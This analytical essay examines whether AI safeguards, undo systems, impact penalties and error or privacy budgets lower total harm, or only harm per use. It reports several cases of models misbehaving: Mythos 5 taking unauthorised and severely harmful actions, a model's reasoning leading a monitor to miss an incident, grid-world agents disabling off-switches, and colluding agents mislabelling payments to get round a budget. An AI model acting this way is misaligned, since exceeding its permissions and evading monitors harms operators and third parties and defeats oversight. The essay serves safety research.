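The four incidents can't show how common this behaviour is. They involved seven runs in which the models had instructions to break into something and lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the problem doesn't depend on a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

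Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

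### A restricted model and its public successor

AI developers also set a threshold when they decide who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or run important software, because attackers could use its hacking skills to do serious damage. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

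Anthropic says that new safeguards made the general release possible. Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5 and send some to a less capable model. These are requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse. In this case, lower risk per use did lead to wider use, because Anthropic had made wider release conditional on lower risk.

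Use would probably have grown somewhat anyway. The restricted programme had already expanded from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and the new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

It is much harder to say whether total risk rose. If the public release multiplied use by 1,000 and nothing else changed, the safeguards would have to remove at least 99.9% of the risk per use to keep the total from rising. But the users changed too. Anthropic had picked the first organisations because they protect systems, so they had little reason to attack anyone, whereas the public includes criminals. The average risk per use could therefore be higher after the release, even if the safeguards work well.

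Some evidence suggests that people and AI agents act more freely when errors seem harmless. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way to bypass the safeguards, and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

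The record of actual misuse is encouraging but short. Anthropic (2026) describes malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of them involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. But the public had Fable 5 for only three days in June before Anthropic suspended it because of US export controls, and access didn't resume until 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). The record therefore covers only about two months of public use, and only the operations that Anthropic caught. Anthropic also says that the 832 banned accounts in its analysis of malicious cyber activity were only a subset of those it banned in that period, so its published counts aren't totals.

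The risk per use may also change. Anthropic made the safeguards strict at launch and wants them to catch fewer harmless requests. Its experience with the checker in Claude Code suggests that this is hard to do without missing more harmful ones. A second stage of review there cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

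### How far the police comparison carries

The evidence from policing is a good reason not to judge an AI safeguard by harm per use alone. It is less useful for predicting how much use will increase or what effect that will have, because AI agents work under very different conditions.

Agents act far more often than police officers use Tasers. Police in England and Wales record about 33,000 Taser uses a year, while Anthropic's sample alone contained nearly a million agent actions. If one in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be about three serious errors among the Taser uses and about 100 among the agent actions. A small risk causes more total harm when the volume is high, but it is also easier to measure. Researchers still don't know to within a factor of ten how often Tasers kill, whereas a few million well-recorded agent actions would be enough to estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000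 quite closely.

An agent's speed makes it harder for people to step in. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its incident, far more than anyone could consider one by one. But an agent seldom has to act as urgently as an officer facing someone with a knife. It can usually stop and ask, with delay as the only downside, so raising the threshold for acting should usually do less harm for agents than for officers.

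Copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time. In four runs of one test, Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Shared flaws don't necessarily raise the average number of errors. If 1,000 officers each have an independent 1% chance of making an error on a given day, they will make about ten errors that day. If 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing on a given day, they will make no errors on most days and 1,000 errors on about one day in 100. A company that can easily reverse ten errors may be unable to reverse 1,000 at once.

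Checks on an AI agent can fail along with it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But a developer who finds a flaw in a model can correct it in every copy at once.

Unlike police use-of-force reports, an agent's log can include the times it asked first or held back, so a developer could count these before and after introducing a safeguard. But harm can be hard to find in logs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. The reasons a model gave in a log may not be why it acted, and the log may not show what happened to the people affected. The Home Office publishes police figures every year, while AI developers largely decide what outsiders can see. Anthropic has, however, given the independent evaluator METR wide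 access to investigate these incidents.

The comparison is weakest for a programmer working alone on a private project, who suffers the consequences of any mistake and so has a good reason to learn what the undo button can reverse. It is much closer when an agent acts on other people's systems, because the harm then falls on someone who had no say in the threshold for acting, as it does when an officer wrongly shocks a suspect. Mistakes don't harm the model, so any caution has to come from its training and instructions, or from the people responsible for what it does.

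## What limits on each action restrict and what they leave uncounted

A limit on each action restricts how much harm that action can do, but not how many actions are taken. Suppose a company caps the harm of each action at 10 units and its agents take 20 actions, for a maximum of 200 units of harm. If the company tightens the cap to 1 unit, people may feel safe enough to let the agents take 1,000 actions. The maximum would then rise to 1,000 units, because the number of actions grew by a larger factor than the cap shrank.

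Actual harm may be far below either maximum. Designers can also go beyond a cap by penalizing the agent for the changes it causes, which gives it a reason to skip actions that aren't worth their impact. Researchers have worked on such penalties for about a decade, mostly in small simulated worlds.

### Penalising impact of any kind

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worry that a very powerful AI could take a harmless-sounding goal to extremes, for example by shutting down the internet to stop spam. Nobody could list every side effect to forbid, so they propose penalising large effects of any kind. The AI would maximise

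U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no success is great enough to justify an enormous impact.

Impact here means the difference between the world with the AI and a world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. One way to measure it is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is with and without itself, and R is the largest gap between the two probabilities:

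R = max |P(values | AI on) − P(values | AI off)|

The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these facts.

Choosing μ is hard. People could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value in between, because people would report and discuss anything the AI visibly did, and that attention could itself be a large impact.

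### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. They call each complete arrangement of the world a state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all N states:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here R(now, s) is how easily the agent can get from the present state to state s, and R(baseline, s) is how easily it could have got there from a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if it had done nothing. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever reach s and 0 if it can't.

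Suppose a robot in a room of three squares by three can push a box but not pull it. The box can be on any of the nine squares and the robot on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states. The box starts in the centre, and from there the robot can reach all 72. Its task is to clear the centre square. If it pushes the box against a wall, it can then only slide the box along that wall, so it can reach 24 states. The penalty is the share of states it can no longer reach, which is 48/72, or 0.67. If it then pushes the box into a corner, the box is stuck and the robot can reach only 8 states. Compared with the start, the penalty is now 64/72, or 0.89.

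A cruder penalty would depend only on whether the robot can restore the original arrangement. It can't in either case, so both would receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the robot would have no reason to keep the box out of the corner. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the crude penalty pushed a box into a corner to save time, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route and left the box where they could still move it.

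Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of extra goals, which they call auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue these goals compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ is the best the agent could expect to do on auxiliary goal i, and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. In the room with the box, suppose the auxiliary goals are to have the box in the centre, the top left corner and the top right corner, and that each Q is 1 if the robot can still achieve the goal and 0 otherwise. Pushing the box against the right-hand wall rules out the centre and the top left corner. The penalty is 2 and the scale is 3, so the robot loses 2λ/3. If clearing the square is worth 1,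 the robot will push the box when λ is below 1.5 and leave it alone when λ is higher.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because of cases like an agent that disables its own off-switch. Doing so makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, which is a reason for people to worry.

### What the comparison leaves out

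The penalty depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which the method compares the agent's action. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible.

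Comparing outcomes with a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start avoids that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a continuing impact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Both teams therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for each change, and the changed world becomes the new starting point. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but also any reason to clean up. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika, Krakovna gives the example of an agent that has to open the front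 door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, it stays open by default, so the agent has no reason to close it.

Pushing the box against the wall incurs a penalty of 0.67. With a stepwise baseline, pushing it on into the corner adds only 0.22, because the first push has already removed most of the options. A robot that makes both pushes still incurs the full 0.89. But if a second robot takes over after the first push, it can make the box permanently stuck for a penalty of only 0.22. A penalty cap of 0.7 would allow both pushes if it applied to each step, but not if it applied to the whole task.

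Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring impact. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no impact. In the discussion under Vika's post, Alex Turner notes that an agent could also break vases on the other side of the planet without penalty, because they would never affect its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.

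### From grids to language models

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds, and it produced the best available outcome in all five. Relative reachability, using a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start, failed two of them. Its agent disabled an off-switch and put a rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected that it would have passed with their baseline and a penalty for gains, so the results are stronger evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of states.

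*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent builds or removes patterns of cells and can damage others by accident. Depending on the task, agents with the penalty caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects caused by agents without it. They earned at least as much reward in three of the four tasks and less in the other. The paper also shows that the formula penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. This is sensible for a single action that somebody does reverse, but it lets an agent take a great many such actions with little penalty.

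Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the idea to language models. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Five overseers, all running on the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every option, each for a different ethical concern. The penalty was the total difference between an option's scores and those of the least harmful option available. After each step, the system adjusted the weight of the penalty:

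new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the model committed an avoidable violation and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
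| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the model committed about 40% fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. This is good evidence that such a penalty can restrain a language model without making it useless, at least in a game.

But the method controls the rate of violations, not their number. A 10% target allows about 10 violations in 100 steps and about 1,000 in 10,000. The adjustment also relaxes the penalty after every step without a violation. If the model became better at avoiding violations, λ would fall and allow riskier options again, which could cancel much of the improvement. Peltzman thought drivers responded to seat belts in this way, and here the designers deliberately built in the response. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, where even a very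 low rate may be too high.

### Many agents that each do little

A penalty on one agent also does not account for how many agents people run. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case in which two low-impact AIs have an enormous effect together. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a huge impact. So people ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one, and design each to act as if the other were switched off. On that assumption, the laser will miss no matter what the AI answers, so answering has little impact. Both AIs answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid.

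Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to get useful work from cautious systems, but harmful outputs could combine in the same way. They acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact "even if no specific AI does so". They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they call a patch rather than a general solution. Indifference might stop AIs from working together to get around the limit, but it wouldn't stop small harms from adding up when no AI is trying to cooperate.

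Suppose each of 100 AIs independently has a 1% chance of crashing a payment network this year. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If each AI's impact is measured by comparing the world with and without it, while the other 99 run in both, each raises the chance of a crash by only about 0.4 percentage points, because the others would often have crashed the network anyway. Even if every AI calculates its impact correctly, the 100 impacts add up to only 37 points, well short of the 63% chance of a crash.

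Researchers disagree about whether a penalty must account for other agents. In the discussion under Vika's post, Koen Holtman argues that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals interact, so researchers need models with at least two agents. Turner thought it should be enough to keep each AI from gaining much power. That may be right for an AI trying to take control, but the payment network fails without any AI gaining power.

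### Undo for agents that use tools

Undo systems limit harm after an action instead of before it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents one for language models that send messages, edit files and change databases. Because people find it hard to judge code by reading it, the paper proposes letting the model act first and having a person check the result, then undo it if it is wrong. If an action can't be undone, the system restricts what the model can access, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

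This deliberately lowers the threshold for action. Patil and colleagues want agents to work with little human supervision, and they think this can be safe because actions can be undone. The argument is sound as long as the undo works and somebody notices the error. They acknowledge that feedback may come late, when other work already depends on the mistake, and that storing old versions takes memory and computing power.

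The system can have the language model write the command that reverses an action. It records whether the reversal worked, so in principle the model should be wrong at most once for each type of action. An agent that uses 500 types of action could still fail 500 times, and many copies running at once could all fail at the same reversal before the system updates its record. For databases and files, the system can instead keep earlier versions, which is slower but more dependable.

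Newer systems undo longer sequences of work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working memory and its environment, but keeps notes on the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. Keeping these notes addresses part of the worry that people who simply roll back mistakes learn nothing from them, but it may also lead to more attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies how to stop small models from repeating failed commands, warns that an agent that keeps trying new commands may do more damage than one that gets stuck.

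Rollback cannot undo what other people have already seen, such as a sent email or a leaked password. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which a developer can always roll back, from the outside world, which the developer can only partly roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and rollback of outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

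Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 as having no effect on the outside world. Of the other 203, they rated 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. These are draft labels. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only half of the ratings matched, and most of the others were more pessimistic. The figures describe which tools are available, not how often agents use them, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's estimate that under 1% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible.

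Their experiments show that an undo command can itself do harm. An agent edited a file, a colleague then changed another paragraph, and restoring the earlier saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, but left the decision to a person when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. In another test, an agent saved a change to a code project and a colleague saved a later one. The standard command for undoing the agent's change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

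Whether an action is reversible can depend on the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab that contained unsaved text in a simple form and then reopened it, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. They conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Their more careful labels also didn't reduce the need for checking. In recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data.

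Some designs don't count reversible changes at all. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for an agent's risky actions much as an insurer would, but excludes changes that the agent can reverse by itself, freely and at once. A thousand such changes would therefore incur no charge, even if a person had to find the bad ones before anyone could reverse them.

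### When repairs can't keep up

The harm from a reversible error depends on how soon someone can reverse it. Suppose a team can fix 20 errors a day, and an error does 1 unit of harm if the team fixes it the same day and 10 units if it has to wait. If agents make 15 errors a day, the team fixes them all that day and the daily harm is 15 units. If confidence in its undo system leads the team to run more agents, and they make 30 errors a day, 10 of those errors have to wait. The daily harm is then 20 + 100 = 120 units, which is eight times as much harm from twice as many errors.

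The backlog also grows by 10 errors a day, reaching 200 after 20 days. Meanwhile, other people build on the faulty work, which makes each repair harder. A company that tests its undo system on one error at a time would measure a cost of 1 and miss both effects.

A flaw shared by many copies of a model can cause the same backlog even if the yearly total of errors doesn't rise. If the flaw caused 1,000 errors at once, this team would need 50 days to fix them. Undo therefore reduces the harm of each error most reliably when errors are rare and spread out. That is also when people are most likely to conclude that they can relax.

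### Whose threshold does a penalty change?

Supporters of impact penalties can reasonably reply to much of this that a penalty reduces the agent's own reward for acting, so a well-scaled one should deter needless actions as well as harmful ones. In the threshold formula, the penalty works like the report a police officer must file after every use of force. An agent that gains 1 from a right action and counts no other loss will act whenever its chance of being right is above the penalty, so a penalty of 0.75 gives a threshold of 75%.

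Limiting each action can greatly reduce harm. In the earlier example with a true error cost of 3, a threshold of 75% kept total harm to 94 units per thousand cases. An agent with no penalty would act in every case and do 1,500 units of harm. The penalised agent would have to handle 16 times as many cases before its total harm reached 1,500, and the benefits would then exceed the harm by 2,000.

If the penalty is too low, more use makes things worse. A penalty of 0.2 leads to the earlier net loss of 480 per thousand cases, so ten times as many cases would mean a net loss of 4,800. If the penalty is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the game and removed every auxiliary option, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ and it never finished when λ was above 1. *RLVP* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer training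 method, where the success rate fell to zero in every run trained with a penalty and no reward for success.

Tests on language models give the reply some support. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of all requested favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. If agents granted risky favours as often as other favours, harmful ones fell from about 34 to 17 per 100 risky requests. Since agents granted slightly fewer favours overall, there was no sign that reducing the harm per favour led to more use.

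Telling a model about a penalty may not be enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models moved further from the best policy, although acting on their own stated confidence would have given much better results. Training can make a model more responsive, as He and colleagues showed with confidence targets. A developer would need to check that a penalty changes the agent's behaviour before relying on it.

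Even a penalty that works perfectly on the agent leaves other decisions to people. They set the penalty's strength, μ or λ, and Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of lowering the penalty until the AI becomes useful shows that they are likely to face pressure to weaken it. They also decide which tasks to hand over, how many copies to run and how closely to check the results. Similarly, a police department can train each officer to use a Taser sparingly and still record more Taser uses because it has equipped more officers.

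The researchers fixed the amount of play in advance in the grid worlds, SafeLife and the text adventure, so these tests can't show how people would respond. In the test with favours, the whole reduction in harm would be cancelled if a company, reassured by the penalty, let its agents handle about twice as many requests.

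## Ways to limit total harm as well as the harm of each error

If a safeguard cuts the average harm per error by 80%, total harm falls only if there are fewer than five times as many errors as before. A company that introduces such a safeguard therefore needs to count errors, and it can calculate in advance how many would cancel the benefit.

Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000 actions a week, and 2% are errors that each do 10 units of harm. That makes 20 errors and 200 units of harm a week. If a safeguard cuts the harm of each error to 2 units, total harm returns to 200 units once there are 100 errors a week. The agents could reach that number by taking 5,000 actions at the old error rate, or 2,500 if the rate doubled because people approved riskier work. If the company monitored only the error rate, it would see no change in the first case. If it monitored only the harm per error,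 it would see an 80% drop in both cases.

The limit also assumes that the safeguard cuts the average harm per error by 80%. If it cuts harm by only 60% in everyday use, total harm passes its old level at 50 errors, and a company waiting for 100 would react too late. The company should remeasure the average harm from time to time and investigate well before errors reach the limit.

### Budgets for the total

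Many software companies use error budgets, which set how many failures a service may have in a period before its team must stop making changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes one from Google for a game service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests correctly. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail on 1,000 of them. Beyond that, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. A freeze makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages. *The CASE Framework* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents, which need human review for more of their actions as the budget runs out.

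An error budget of this kind, like Overman and Bayati's target for violations, limits the rate of errors, not the total. To limit total harm, a company would have to cap the number of errors, with a cap that stays fixed or grows more slowly than use. It would also have to keep to the budget when that is inconvenient, and Google's *Implementing SLOs* treats a formal commitment to do so as a precondition.

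Privacy budgets limit the total privacy loss across queries. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that no answer reveals much about any one person. If a query has a privacy loss of ε, including or removing one person's data can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining losses, k such queries have a total loss of at most kε. One query with a loss of 0.1 can change a probability by at most about 11%. Fifty of these queries have a combined limit of 5, which allows a factor of about 148. A system with a budget of 1 would answer the first ten and refuse the rest.

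Giving each user a separate budget may not be enough. The web standards body W3C is drafting a system that lets advertisers measure which ads lead to purchases, and its design gave each advertiser its own privacy budget in each browser. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that an advertiser can learn more than its budget allows even if nobody colludes, because one advertiser's results influence the data that others later query. They recommend a single budget that all advertisers share. But an attacker could then set up many fake websites to use up the shared budget, so they also limit how much of it each site can use and how many sites can draw on it after one user action. The draft standard has adopted their method.

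In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes giving AI agents a shared budget for unrecoverable losses and tests the idea in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable losses a day. The company can usually recover part of an order's value, so the system counts only 52% of each order's price against the budget. The actual loss should exceed that amount only 5% of the time. A $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the budget, so the system would allow 24 such orders a day and block the next.

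When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, the limits on individual orders let every purchase through, and losses averaged 2.4 times what the company tolerated. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times that amount. With the shared budget, losses stayed at about half the tolerated amount in both cases. The figure of 48 is partly due to keeping the tolerance at $250,000 as the number of agents grew, and a company with 1,000 agents might accept larger losses.

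Agents can evade a limit on each order by splitting tasks into smaller orders. In the simulation, attackers moved $1.5 million this way. The shared budget let through only $459,000 however finely they split the orders, because it charges by value rather than by number of orders. Mislabelling was more effective. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Mohammadi therefore wants a trusted system, not the agent, to classify each action and to charge the highest matching rate for anything it doesn't recognise.

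Strict caps also block useful work. During the rush, the budget allowed only 14% of the proposed purchases, and once it was spent, ordinary purchases stopped until the next period. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra purchases per period restored that later activity to 93% but added $75,000 in exposure. The exceptions also need a limit, or they become a way around the budget.

A budget for irreversible harm can leave out the errors that an undo function encourages. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), an earlier proposal for military AI agents, gives a fully reversible action a score of zero, so it leaves out reversible changes just as the insurance-style charge in the last section did. Counting the expected repair time for each reversible action toward the budget would correct this.

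Software outside the agent should enforce its budget, because agents may not keep to one unaided. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five leading agents and found that capability was only weakly related to how well they estimated their remaining budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 incidents of agents overspending and explains how retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

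A simpler option is to cap the number of attempts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the largest number that keeps the risk within a tolerance T:

K = ln(1 − Th/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Here e is the chance that an attempt causes the harm, and h is the chance that an attempt ends the task for any reason, including success. If e is 0.1%, h is 5% and the tolerated chance of harm per task is 1%, the agent may make up to 13 attempts. But a company that runs 100 such tasks has about a 62% chance of at least one harmful event, so it must limit the number of tasks as well as the attempts per task.

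AI providers already limit how fast customers can use their models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute on its lowest tier and 4,000 on a higher one. These limits prevent overload and some abuse, but even 50 requests a minute is 72,000 a day, enough to allow a great many errors.

### Approval rules that undo does not loosen

A company can add an undo function without relaxing its approval rules. Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm of an error by 80%, from 9 to 1.8, in the earlier example of 1,000 cases with evenly spread probabilities. The table compares three thresholds the company could then choose.

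| Situation | Action threshold | Errors | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 90% | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Safeguard, same threshold | 90% | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| Safeguard, slightly lower threshold | 78% | 24 | 44 | 152 |
| Safeguard, threshold with the highest net benefit | 64% | 64 | 115 | 179 |

Keeping the old threshold cuts total harm by four-fifths but gives up about half of the possible net benefit. At a threshold of 64%, errors rise nearly 13-fold, far above the fivefold limit. A threshold of 78% looks like a good compromise, because it achieves about four-fifths of the possible increase in net benefit without raising total harm. A real company wouldn't know these figures in advance, but it could lower its threshold in small steps and stop when total harm approached its old level.

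The people who add the undo function shouldn't decide alone how much an AI agent may do without approval. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a limit on what a customer-facing agent may do by itself, with larger actions going to a person for approval. People outside the development team would review the limit. A second limit would apply to the agent's combined actions over a period.

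Auto mode, the automatic checker in Claude Code, has some fixed rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the checker should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere. Better snapshots wouldn't relax that rule. If the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software also goes back to asking the user.

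Users can defeat a strict rule by turning it off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports it analysed, and that some users had chosen it to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

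### When reviewers tire

Asking people to approve more actions can make them check each one less carefully. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous command that had replaced one of their routine requests. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell.

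Auto mode let through 11% of the same commands, compared with 86% for the testers, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through in total. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts grew by a similar amount, auto mode would still greatly reduce the number that succeed.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public projects. These reviewers approved the code in 28% of the first tenth of their reviews and 42% of the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which suggests that habit played some part. The agents may also have improved during the seven months studied, which would justify more approvals.

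*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, but only 42% did when the reviewer saw just the riskiest 64% of actions. This result depends on the assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but they missed most dangerous commands from the start.

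*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues for treating human attention as a limited resource, like money and risk. A company could reserve that attention for irreversible actions and for whole plans, which people seem to consider more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but 3% of the permission requests.

### Charging for reversals

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, hires private companies to find payments that hospitals and doctors shouldn't have received. These auditors earn a share of what Medicare recovers. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2021), a contract from the agency that runs Medicare, requires an auditor to repay its fee if the hospital or doctor wins an appeal at any level.

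Repaying the fee removes the profit from a wrong denial but adds no further penalty. Suppose the fee is 1 and pursuing a denial costs the auditor 0.1. If every wrong denial leads to a repayment, the auditor still profits on average from any denial with more than a 10% chance of being right. To raise that threshold to 50%, Medicare would have to charge the auditor another 0.8 for each reversal, on top of the repayment. If hospitals appeal only half of the wrong denials and repayment is the only consequence, the auditor does better by denying every claim, because it keeps the fee on the wrong denials that aren't appealed.

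Medicare can also limit how much auditors do in the future if they make too many errors. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* responds to complaints that auditors faced no penalty when their decisions were frequently reversed. It requires auditors to lose fewer than 10% of first-level appeals and to be accurate at least 95% of the time. If they fail, CMS can reduce how many medical records they may request.

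The results are not encouraging. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that auditors denied 35,000 claims in 2019. Hospitals and doctors appealed almost 20,000 of those denials and won at least partly in 56% of those appeals, or nearly a third of all denials. That share isn't directly comparable with the 10% limit, which excludes some kinds of case. There may have been even more wrong denials without the charge, but these figures can't show that.

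With AI agents, it is less obvious whom to charge, because the developer trained the model but the user may have turned off approvals. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that the company providing an agent keep a reserve that pays out automatically for verified harm. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) would instead require a deposit before each action, to cover any loss that remains after recovery.

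Charging the provider for mistakes gives it a reason to make the agent more cautious, but a fully compensated user has less reason to check the agent's work. Splitting the charge between them would give both some reason to be careful. Charging for reversals also gives people a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected, so a company should charge at least as much for mistakes that auditors find later.

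### Audits that report totals

Medicare also checks random samples of claims to estimate how many payments were wrong, according to AAPC, an association for medical coders. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2023 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* puts the rate in traditional Medicare at 7.38%, and Texas Medical Association's *Medicare May Seek Payment Recoupment for 2023 Claims* puts the total at $31 billion. Both numbers matter because the total can rise even when the rate falls. For example, if the rate fell to 7% while Medicare's payments grew by 10%, the total would be about $32 billion.

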